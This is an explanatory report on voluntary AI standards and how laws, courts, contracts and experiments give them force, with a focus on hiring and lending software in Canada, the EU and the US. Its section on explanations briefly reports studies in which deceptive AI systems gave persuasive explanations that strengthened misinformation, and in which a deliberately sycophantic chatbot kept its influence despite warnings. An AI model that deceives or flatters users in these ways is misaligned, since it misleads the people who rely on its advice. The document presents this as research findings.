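The Directive requires much more access to software than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification may withhold its source code if the auditors decide they can do the audit without it. Under the Directive, a department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as an audit or a court case, and to let outside experts examine it. A supplier that refuses these terms should lose the contract.

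### One applicant, two employers

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the 2023 amendments extended the Directive to the government's internal services, which include hiring. A federal department that used the delivery company's screening model would therefore have duties that the company does not.

| | CAN/DGSI 101 | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Most federal institutions |
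| What the public can read | The standard, free of charge; no known central register of users' assessments | The Directive, each system's impact assessment and, from Level II, the outside review or a summary |
| What can follow a breach | Loss of a certificate or a contract, if there is one | Any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate |

Someone applying to the department could look up the model's impact level first, but an applicant to the delivery company would have to rely on what the company chose to disclose. Canada's federal AI bill, which might have set rules for private employers, died in Parliament in 2025.

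The Directive's duties are stronger than its penalties, which are at the Treasury Board's discretion and apply to institutions and officials. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, but the Directive does not promise compensation to an applicant whom a badly tested model rejected. A private company that broke a contract requiring CAN/DGSI 101 might face a heavier penalty, but it would pay its customer, not the applicant.

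### The accessibility standard

Canada has another voluntary AI standard, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, which deals with disability and comes from a federal body, Accessibility Standards Canada. The body's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) says that the standard applies to federally regulated entities, which include banks and airlines. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could be a step towards making them compulsory.

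CAN/DGSI 101 sets minimum requirements, while Accessibility Standards Canada aims for the highest level of accessibility. The contents list of Accessibility Standards Canada's AI standard (2025) shows that it covers disabled people's role in creating, deploying and overseeing AI systems, as well as their needs as users, such as accessible explanations and ways to give feedback. An appeals process that works only by telephone would be useless to many deaf applicants, even if an auditor had confirmed that it existed.

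The standard also has a section on statistical discrimination in assistive technology, and the same problem affects hiring. A model learns from common patterns, so it tends to make more mistakes about people who are unlike most others in the data. Suppose the delivery company starts scoring recorded video answers, and ten of its 2,000 applicants have a speech impairment. Wrongly rejecting eight of the ten would raise the overall error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The company's regular comparison of men and women would probably not reveal this. Comparing disabled applicants as a group with other applicants might not reveal it either, because a speech impairment and a bad back affect a video interview very differently.

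People with disabilities are more likely to think of such cases. At least 30% of the experts on each of the body's committees must be people with disabilities, and the body pays disabled members to take part. This partly solves the funding problem that keeps consumer groups and charities out of SC 42. The 17 members listed for the AI standard included employees of Adobe and of D2L, an education software company, but most of the others came from universities, public bodies and disability organisations.

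## How laws, courts and contracts use voluntary standards

Accessibility Standards Canada can ask a minister to make its standards compulsory, but most voluntary AI standards gain legal force less directly. A law may give an advantage to companies that follow a standard, a judge may use one to decide whether a company was careful enough, or a customer may write one into a contract.

### The presumption of conformity in EU law

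The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not quantify.

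Article 40 lets a provider rely on harmonised standards to show that it meets these requirements. A standard gets that status in four steps:

1. The Commission requests it. The first AI request went out in May 2023, before the Act was final, and the European Commission replaced it in June 2025 with one based on the adopted text.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write it. They set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies.
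3. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act and with its own request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This is known as citing the standard.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

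Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which moves the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a company in Dublin sells software that ranks job applicants, and its logs follow a cited standard. A regulator who thinks the logs are inadequate has to show how they fall short of the Act. Because the standard is voluntary, a competitor may design its own logging method, but it has to persuade the regulator that the method complies.

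The presumption covers only the parts of the Act that the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to those parts. A logging standard would therefore not help the Dublin supplier against a complaint about biased training data. Codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI models, give no presumption.

Harmonised standards matter even more because many providers assess their own compliance. The Dublin supplier needs no outside auditor before it launches its software. Providers of some biometric systems normally need one, but they can assess their own compliance if they have fully applied harmonised standards.

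### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not earn the presumption

European committees prefer to reuse international standards, and agreements with ISO let them adopt these in full. CEN did this with ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026. But the Commission has not cited it, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality-management system that the Act requires. The Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

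The main difference is in how each treats risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages risks to objectives it has set, using criteria it has written. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and a provider cannot substitute its own objectives for the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the Dublin supplier finds that its software gives low scores to people who took time off to care for a relative. Under ISO/IEC 42001 it must assess how this affects applicants, but a manager may then accept the risk under the company's own criteria. The Act gives the supplier less discretion. It must first reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and only then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

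The Act also gives a company less choice about what to include. A company can leave its hiring software out of the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it cannot exempt a high-risk product from the Act. The quality system that the Act requires must cover specific legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

A certified company still has a head start, since it already controls its documents and audits itself. Dhiman argues that a company can use the same controls and evidence for voluntary certification and legal conformity, but warns that the two are not interchangeable. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed an emotion-recognition system with a checklist from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The improved system met the checklist's criteria for reliability and fairness, but they similarly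 concluded that this result could not prove compliance with the Act.

### EN 18286

The Commission therefore asked for a new quality-management standard. JTC 21 issued a draft, prEN 18286, on 30 October 2025. Article 17 of the Act lists what a provider's quality system must cover, including design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. The draft turns these requirements into controls that organisations can implement and audit, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

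CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) deals with the mismatch in definitions by grouping terms related to the AI Act separately from the usual management-system vocabulary, as its contents list shows.

The final standard, EN 18286:2026, contains both requirements and guidance and applies to providers in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, predicts stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC helped write the standard from the beginning, and it made this prediction too soon after publication for anyone to have measured the effects.

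EN 18286 is still a standard about how a company runs its work. It gives the Dublin supplier a presumption that its quality system meets Article 17, but the supplier must show separately that the ranking software is accurate enough and its training data are suitable. If any harmonised standard limits the gap between groups of applicants, it will more likely be one on data or accuracy.

JTC 21 is also preparing a report on how all these standards fit together. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

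Many smaller companies may not need all of EN 18286. The Act originally let only microenterprises set up a simplified quality system, and the 2026 amendments extend this to all small and medium-sized companies.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. By early 2026 no standard had been cited, and providers faced a deadline in August.

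| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's first request |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| June 2025 | Commission's replacement request |
| October 2025 | Draft of EN 18286 opens for comment |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 24 July 2026 | EU publishes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 14 October 2026 | Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses such as hiring and credit |
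| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the AI Act and postponed some of its rules. Those for hiring, credit and similar uses moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved by a year. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates.

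According to the regulation's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act needs. JTC 21's lateness therefore clearly contributed to the delay, but the committee was not solely responsible.

The delay may also have lasting effects, because the Act has an exemption for systems already on sale. If the Dublin supplier launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify. AI products change often, though, so some will lose the exemption quickly.

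EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited under the Act so far. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

Going from adoption to citation took about three months. If the remaining standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC need to finish them by about the start of September 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the December deadline. Even then, companies would have almost no time to adapt.

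The Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption, if standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. According to the extract from the Act's preamble reproduced by Springlex (2024), it should first consider whether a delay is due to the standard's technical complexity. That makes common specifications harder to adopt on subjects such as bias and robustness, where delays are easiest to attribute to complexity and gaps in protection could matter most.

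### Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

*James Elliott Construction*, decided in October 2016, concerned an Irish builder that had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier for breach of contract, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

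The Court decided that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over the process. But it held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the rock met the contract's quality requirement.

The same reasoning could apply to AI standards. If a customer sues the Dublin supplier because its software keeps rejecting good candidates, following a cited standard may help the supplier with the regulator but not settle the contract claim. A private dispute about EN 18286 could also reach the Court of Justice, which would decide what a clause written by JTC 21 means.

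The second ruling, in March 2024, was about public access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that releasing the texts would harm their publishers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others, which it held created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

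The ruling gives people a strong basis for requesting a cited standard from the Commission. A rejected job applicant, for example, can now use it to ask for EN 18286. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or oblige CEN to put its catalogue online. It also does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited, so a person who wants to know what certification to that standard involves will usually still have to buy it.

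Many European standards reproduce ISO and IEC texts, and in late 2024 the two bodies took the Commission to the EU's General Court over its release of such standards. If they lose, they will have a financial reason to keep their texts out of European law, and the EU might then have to write more standards from scratch, as it did with EN 18286. If they win, companies may still have to buy texts that help determine their legal duties.

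### State laws and negligence in the United States

American lawmakers have instead tried giving a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. The best-known example, Colorado's AI law of 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent.

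Colorado postponed the law and then, as Dhiman reports, repealed and replaced it in 2026. Companies can no longer rely on the original defence, so older guides that recommend ISO/IEC 42001 certification as protection in Colorado are out of date.

Texas has a narrower provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a certified company could reasonably argue that the standard counts as such a framework.

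It is unclear what "substantially complies" means here. NIST's profile contains over two hundred suggested actions, all optional, and offers no certificate. A Texas court might have to decide how many actions a company can skip and still substantially comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be easier to show to a judge, though it may not cover the product in dispute.

The Texas defence may also matter little to rejected applicants. The law bans only intentional discrimination, and a gap in results between groups does not prove intent by itself. A company whose software accidentally disadvantages women may therefore not have broken this law or need the defence, although older civil-rights laws still apply. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law.

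Standards can also matter in negligence cases, which turn on whether a company took reasonable care. American courts generally treat an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In the classic ruling, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers at the time, but the court still found the owners of these two tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

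By the same logic, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help a lender show that it had a serious process, but a court could still find that process inadequate. The records kept for certification could also hurt the lender. If a manager signed a document accepting a 15-point gap in approval rates, the applicants' lawyers would probably show it to the jury. If a company has no certificate, opponents can ask why it ignored a well-known standard.

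The prospect of a lawsuit could therefore teach some companies to write less down, unless courts give enough credit to honest records.

### Contracts and public purchasing

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding without any new law. A city that buys software for ranking job applicants can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to follow CAN/DGSI 101 or to reach level 3 for users under IEEE 7001. If the supplier breaks its promise, the city can withhold payment, end the contract or demand that the supplier fix the problem, depending on the terms.

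A buyer with enough money and expertise can also get much more from a standard than its text requires by adding requirements that the drafting committees left out. For example, a tender could require shortlisting rates within five percentage points of each other on test data chosen by the city. It could also ask for the statement of applicability, which certified companies need not publish.

Most buyers probably have less of both. Asking for a certificate is much quicker for a purchasing officer than writing a test for bias, but the certificate may not cover the product. Small suppliers may also lose contracts because they cannot afford an audit, even if their software is better.

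Under EU purchasing law, a public tender that refers to a standard must normally accept an equivalent solution, which protects suppliers from tenders that favour one rival. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement calls for public buyers, where appropriate, to base their specifications on international standards and to specify performance rather than design.

In the United States, agencies and buyers increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline, according to Dhiman. In January 2025, the new administration rescinded the federal order that had promoted the framework, but the framework remains in wide use. Purchasing habits can apparently keep a voluntary standard influential after a change of government.

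### World trade rules

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member countries that regulate a product to use the relevant international standard, if one exists, as a basis for their rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the international standard and serves certain aims, including health and safety, is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

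Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which exports a different species, pointed to an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. The EU had to change its regulation.

An exporter's government could make a similar complaint about EN 18286, arguing that ISO/IEC 42001 is the relevant international standard and that the EU had no good reason to write another. The EU would reply that a standard built around an organisation's own objectives is an ineffective way to protect people's rights. That reply looks fairly strong, because the two standards have different purposes and EN 18286 is itself voluntary.

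Such a complaint faces two further obstacles. First, the agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a medical scanner that contains AI than to hiring software that runs online, and the WTO's rules for services give standards less weight. Second, the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can often block a final ruling by appealing.

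The trade rules probably influence how governments write laws more than how they settle disputes. A small country without its own AI experts has good reasons to copy SC 42's work, because doing so saves effort, makes exports easier and reduces the risk of a complaint. This makes it more important who takes part in SC 42, since its texts may end up in the law of countries that never sent anyone to a meeting.

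It also gives international committees an advantage over national ones. The WTO's principles for deciding what counts as an international standard include openness to all members and consensus. ISO and IEC easily meet these principles. The IEEE maintains that its standards qualify too, although individuals rather than countries vote on them. CAN/DGSI 101 is a national standard, so no other country has to take it into account.

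### Canada without an AI act

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a government bill introduced in June 2022, would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. It left much of the detail to later regulations, which could have referred to standards. The bill lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament, ending the session, in January 2025.

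Canada therefore has no general federal AI law that gives a private employer credit for following CAN/DGSI 101. An employer could still offer the standard as evidence in court or before a human-rights tribunal.

That evidence would have limited weight. Canadian human-rights law considers the effects of a decision as well as the intention behind it, so a careful process does not excuse a discriminatory result. In negligence, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999) that following official safety rules does not automatically amount to reasonable care. A motorcyclist had fallen after a tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track in a city street, and the Court found the railway companies negligent even though the gap complied with the rules. A voluntary standard should carry less weight than those rules did.

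### Should private committees fill in the law?

Supporters of the European system argue that committees can work faster than parliaments, know more about the technology and produce rules that work across borders. The EU's experience weakens the argument about speed. The first harmonised AI standard took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to citation, slightly longer than the whole AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

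The comparison is a little harsh, since JTC 21 started work before legislators had settled the text and then had to adapt to a revised request. Committees can revise a standard without reopening the law, which should save time later, but so far the legislature has had to wait for the committee.

The arguments from expertise and trade are stronger. Few members of parliament could specify a useful log format, and a supplier that sells in 27 countries benefits from using the same format in all of them. These are good reasons to let engineers settle technical questions, but the AI Act also leaves them questions that are not technical.

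The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes a problem with having private organisations write these standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to help minimise risks to fundamental rights, which requires them to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems. For example, if their joint committee, JTC 21, tells providers how to test hiring software for bias, it has to pick one of the competing measures of fairness, and voters cannot remove the committee if they dislike its choice.

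EU law has restricted such delegation since 1958, when the Court of Justice held in *Meroni* that European institutions could not give wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. It is unsettled whether AI standards breach that limit.

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, filed a related complaint with the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* rulings require the Commission to make standards drafting open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, along with committees' minutes and working documents.

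In its reply, the European Commission listed its controls at each stage. It writes the request and receives a progress report every six months. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after citation.

The Commission also acknowledged that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to, Commission officials had answered that they held none.

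In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press standards bodies to be more transparent and made several suggestions. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether legislators should have given these choices to committees.

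The Commission's review works well against some flaws in a draft standard, such as ignoring human oversight, because officials could compare the draft with the Act and reject it. The review is weaker where the Act is vague. For example, the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a standard allowing a gap of 5 points and one allowing 20 might both be compatible with it, and the Commission would have little legal basis for preferring the stricter one.

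Harmonised standards are voluntary, as defenders can point out, so a provider that dislikes the committee's choice can prove compliance in another way. But the alternative costs more and is riskier, and few small companies are likely to take it. It also doesn't help job applicants, because they cannot choose which method an employer's supplier uses.

A better reply is that, without standards, Parliament would probably still not set a number, and each provider would choose its own in private, with a financial interest in the result. A committee that includes consumer representatives and that the Commission oversees is better than that. Courts could develop limits case by case, but this would take years and depend on applicants who can afford to sue.

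The case for delegating to standards committees is therefore quite good for a text like EN 18286, which mostly turns existing legal duties into procedures. It is much weaker for standards that decide which errors count as bias and how many are tolerable. For those, legislators or the Commission could set the measure and the limit for each important use, after a public debate, and leave the committee to work out how to test for them. The Commission could do this through common specifications, but only if the conditions for using them are met. Politicians would have to defend unpopular limits, which may be one reason they have left the job to committees.

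## Experiments on ethics codes, design methods and certification labels

A law or contract can give a company a reason to adopt a standard, but job applicants benefit only if the people who build and run the software change what they do. Experiments are a good way to find out whether they do, because if researchers decide at random who sees a text or a label, the people who see it should be similar on average to those who don't.

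The experiments below tested small interventions, such as showing developers a code of ethics or putting a label on an imaginary product. None of them assigned whole organisations to adopt an AI standard.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered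 11 short dilemmas, mostly adapted from questions developers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, involved writing software to evade a test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

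The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points on a single dilemma, and correcting for 11 tests lowers that chance. The largest gap among professionals was 21 points, on a dilemma about intellectual property. But students showed almost no gap on the same dilemma, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

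The experiment loosely replicated one from 1998, in which Cleek and Leonard gave business students a corporate code and also found no significant effect. However, McNamara and colleagues cite six other studies, mostly from outside computing, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

News stories may work better than codes. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any real events, and none of the 19 had agreed to write the test-evading software. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

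This experiment tests step 3 of the four steps from text to system behaviour, whether practice changes, and it measures only what people say they would do. The ACM code is also easy to ignore, because nobody audits developers against it. The result is therefore most relevant to lists of principles such as the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and to companies that email a standard to their staff and do nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, under which a named manager has to approve the remaining risks and an auditor checks the signature.

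### Does a design method change what designers propose?

Under IEEE 7000, project teams use three ethical theories to draw out people's values. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared this technique with product roadmapping, an ordinary way of planning a product's features. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, who worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine system.

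The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap based on technology, competitors and users' needs. Some weeks later, after six more hours of teaching on the ethical theories, they planned the same product again. This time they listed benefits and harms to anyone affected, then effects on people's character, and finally personal principles that the product might support or undermine. The telemedicine students worked in teams, so the averages below are per person or team.

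| | Roadmap | New ideas from the ethical method |
|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas related to values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The kinds of ideas also changed. Technical values, such as ease of use, made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but 5% of those from the ethical method. Values concerning individuals, such as control over one's time, rose from 19% to 51%. The question about character led students to ask whether patients would become impatient if they could always reach a doctor online. Hardly anyone considered the environment with either method, even though a digital teddy bear eventually becomes electronic waste.

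The contrast between zero and ten adverse effects is less impressive than it looks because students were explicitly asked for harms only in the ethical task. Every student also did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better and had received more teaching by the second task. Bednar and Spiekermann partly allowed for this by counting an idea only the first time a student mentioned it, which works against the ethical method. They acknowledge that the fixed order calls for caution.

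A better comparison would randomly assign half of the students to use the three theories and tell the other half to list everyone the product could hurt, with the same amount of time for both groups. If both groups found about ten harms, the benefit would come from being asked to look for harms rather than from the philosophy. Ideally, independent researchers would run it, since Spiekermann was one of the lead developers of IEEE 7000.

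The study covers the beginning of step 3. It is fairly good evidence that structured questions make designers write down concerns an ordinary plan would leave out. But nobody built the products, and no manager had to decide whether to pay for any of the students' ideas.

### Do certification labels change what users do?

Experiments on labels mostly test how customers react to a certificate. They do not show that a certified company's software is better. They provide indirect evidence about step 2, adoption, because companies have more reason to seek a certificate if customers prefer certified products.

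Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 adults in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and sex. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria for digital services, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

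| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but the study had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Participants also rated descriptions of the systems without using them.

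Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, used a stronger design. One hundred people in Germany and Austria looked at fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. Labels were paired with products at random, so differences between products could not explain the results. Trust and intention to use rose with the level on the label, and participants said they would pay more for higher-rated products.

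Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the intermediate label. Pfeuffer concludes that labels with several levels should be compulsory. There is a good argument for this, because under a voluntary scheme the maker of a bad product can leave the label off, and customers may then assume the product is average. The same could happen with ISO/IEC 42001, since a company that fails its audit does not have to make the failure public.

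Other studies have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online experiment, found that seals on AI systems generally did not raise trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. Differences in trust in the issuer could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Most people have never heard of the firms that audit AI management systems, so a certificate from one of them may affect a bank's purchasing department much more than a loan applicant.

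Older research on labels is also divided. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews work on websites and automated investment advice, citing some studies that found no effect and others in which seals increased trust. One cited study describes a tipping point, with labels increasing trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that applies to AI products, labels would be most helpful for selling the products that need the most scrutiny.

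### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it matches how well a system works, so a useful label should raise trust in good systems without raising it in bad ones. A label that raises trust in both alike does harm, because more people will rely on the bad systems.

Suppose 100 hiring tools are on sale, of which 50 are accurate. If certifiers approve 40 of the accurate tools and 10 of the others, then 80% of certified tools are accurate, and an employer is right to trust them more than the average tool. If certifiers approve 25 of each kind, half of the certified tools are accurate, the same share as in the whole market, so an employer would be wrong to trust them more.

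The Swiss survey and Pfeuffer's experiment cannot distinguish between these cases. Pfeuffer deliberately studied perceived trustworthiness, and the invented fridges had no real quality for the labels to reflect. The experiment shows that a label can influence customers even when it reflects no real quality. This is a reason to worry about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in advertisements, since the audit does not measure a product's accuracy.

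Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 felt that the label's "fair user interaction" criterion covered what its name had led them to expect. In the survey, 81% of respondents preferred AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns.

An experiment can show whether a label improves people's judgement only if it varies the quality of the system as well as the label. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an online study that varied both. In it, 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it about a tenth more and were slightly less vigilant. Once they had used it, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate, and people whose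 certified system performed badly were especially disappointed.

The certificate also led people to follow correct advice more often, particularly when the system was unreliable. Users also need to reject wrong advice, so this result covers only part of good judgement. The summary is second-hand and comes from a company that sells AI services, so its details are less certain than those of the other studies. If the main result holds, certificates matter most when users cannot easily see a system's mistakes. This is usually true of loan applicants and rejected job-seekers, but less so of people who use a navigation app every day and soon learn how good it is.

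### Do explanations and disclosures help people judge a system?

Standards such as IEEE 7001 are based on the assumption that people are better off if a system explains itself. Experiments on this assumption start after step 4, when the system already has this feature, and researchers test whether it helps anyone.

Explanations from AI systems can mislead people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants judged news headlines or trivia statements with the help of an AI system. Some, chosen at random, saw only its true-or-false verdict, while others also saw a reason. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. An inspector who gets a fluent answer from a care robot's "why" button therefore can't conclude from it that the button helps residents.

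*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with them. Labelling the chatbot as AI did not significantly change what people thought of it. More explicit warnings, about sycophancy or its effects, reduced trust by a small amount (0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations) but had little effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice. Surveys that measure only trust could therefore overstate how useful a warning is.

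Telling people about a system's limits has had mixed results. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) measured the gap between lay users' trust in a model and indicators of its actual performance. Whether and how the researchers exposed the model's limitations had a statistically significant effect on this gap in three of six comparisons for trust during the task. The set of examples that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation. A company that demonstrated its system with flattering examples could probably mislead customers even if it also published an honest list of limitations.

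Disclosing how often a system is right has the clearest benefit. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants used advice from an AI system to judge who was telling the truth. When they weren't told that the AI was poor, they did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once they learned its accuracy, for example that it had been right in only one of five cases. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) put people in a simulated market with good and bad AI products and found that even partial disclosure of quality could improve their decisions overall.

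These two experiments suggest that standards should require companies to publish measured performance. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this. Disclosure is simplest where there is a right answer, as in lie detection, and harder for a lender, which can measure defaults only among the borrowers it approved.

### How to run a trial on an AI standard

Researchers could test all of the steps together by randomly assigning organisations to adopt a standard. This would be expensive but feasible, and a trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has already used random assignment in a similar setting. CAN/DGSI 101 would be a good choice, because it is free and there are many organisations of the size it addresses. A trial could work like this:

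1. Recruit 200 employers that use software to score job applicants and are willing to adopt the standard if someone helps them.
2. Put the same test applications through every employer's software. A panel of recruiters has already agreed which of the fictional applicants are qualified, so the researchers can count how many of those the software wrongly rejects, both overall and in each group.
3. Draw lots. Half of the employers get free help and an audit immediately, and the other half get the same offer 18 months later.
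4. After 18 months, before the second half begins, repeat the test with new applications. The testers should not know which employers are in which half.
5. Compare everyone in the first half with everyone in the second, including employers that gave up.

The employers that finish are likely to be the more careful ones, so leaving out those that don't would bring back the selection effect that the lottery removed.

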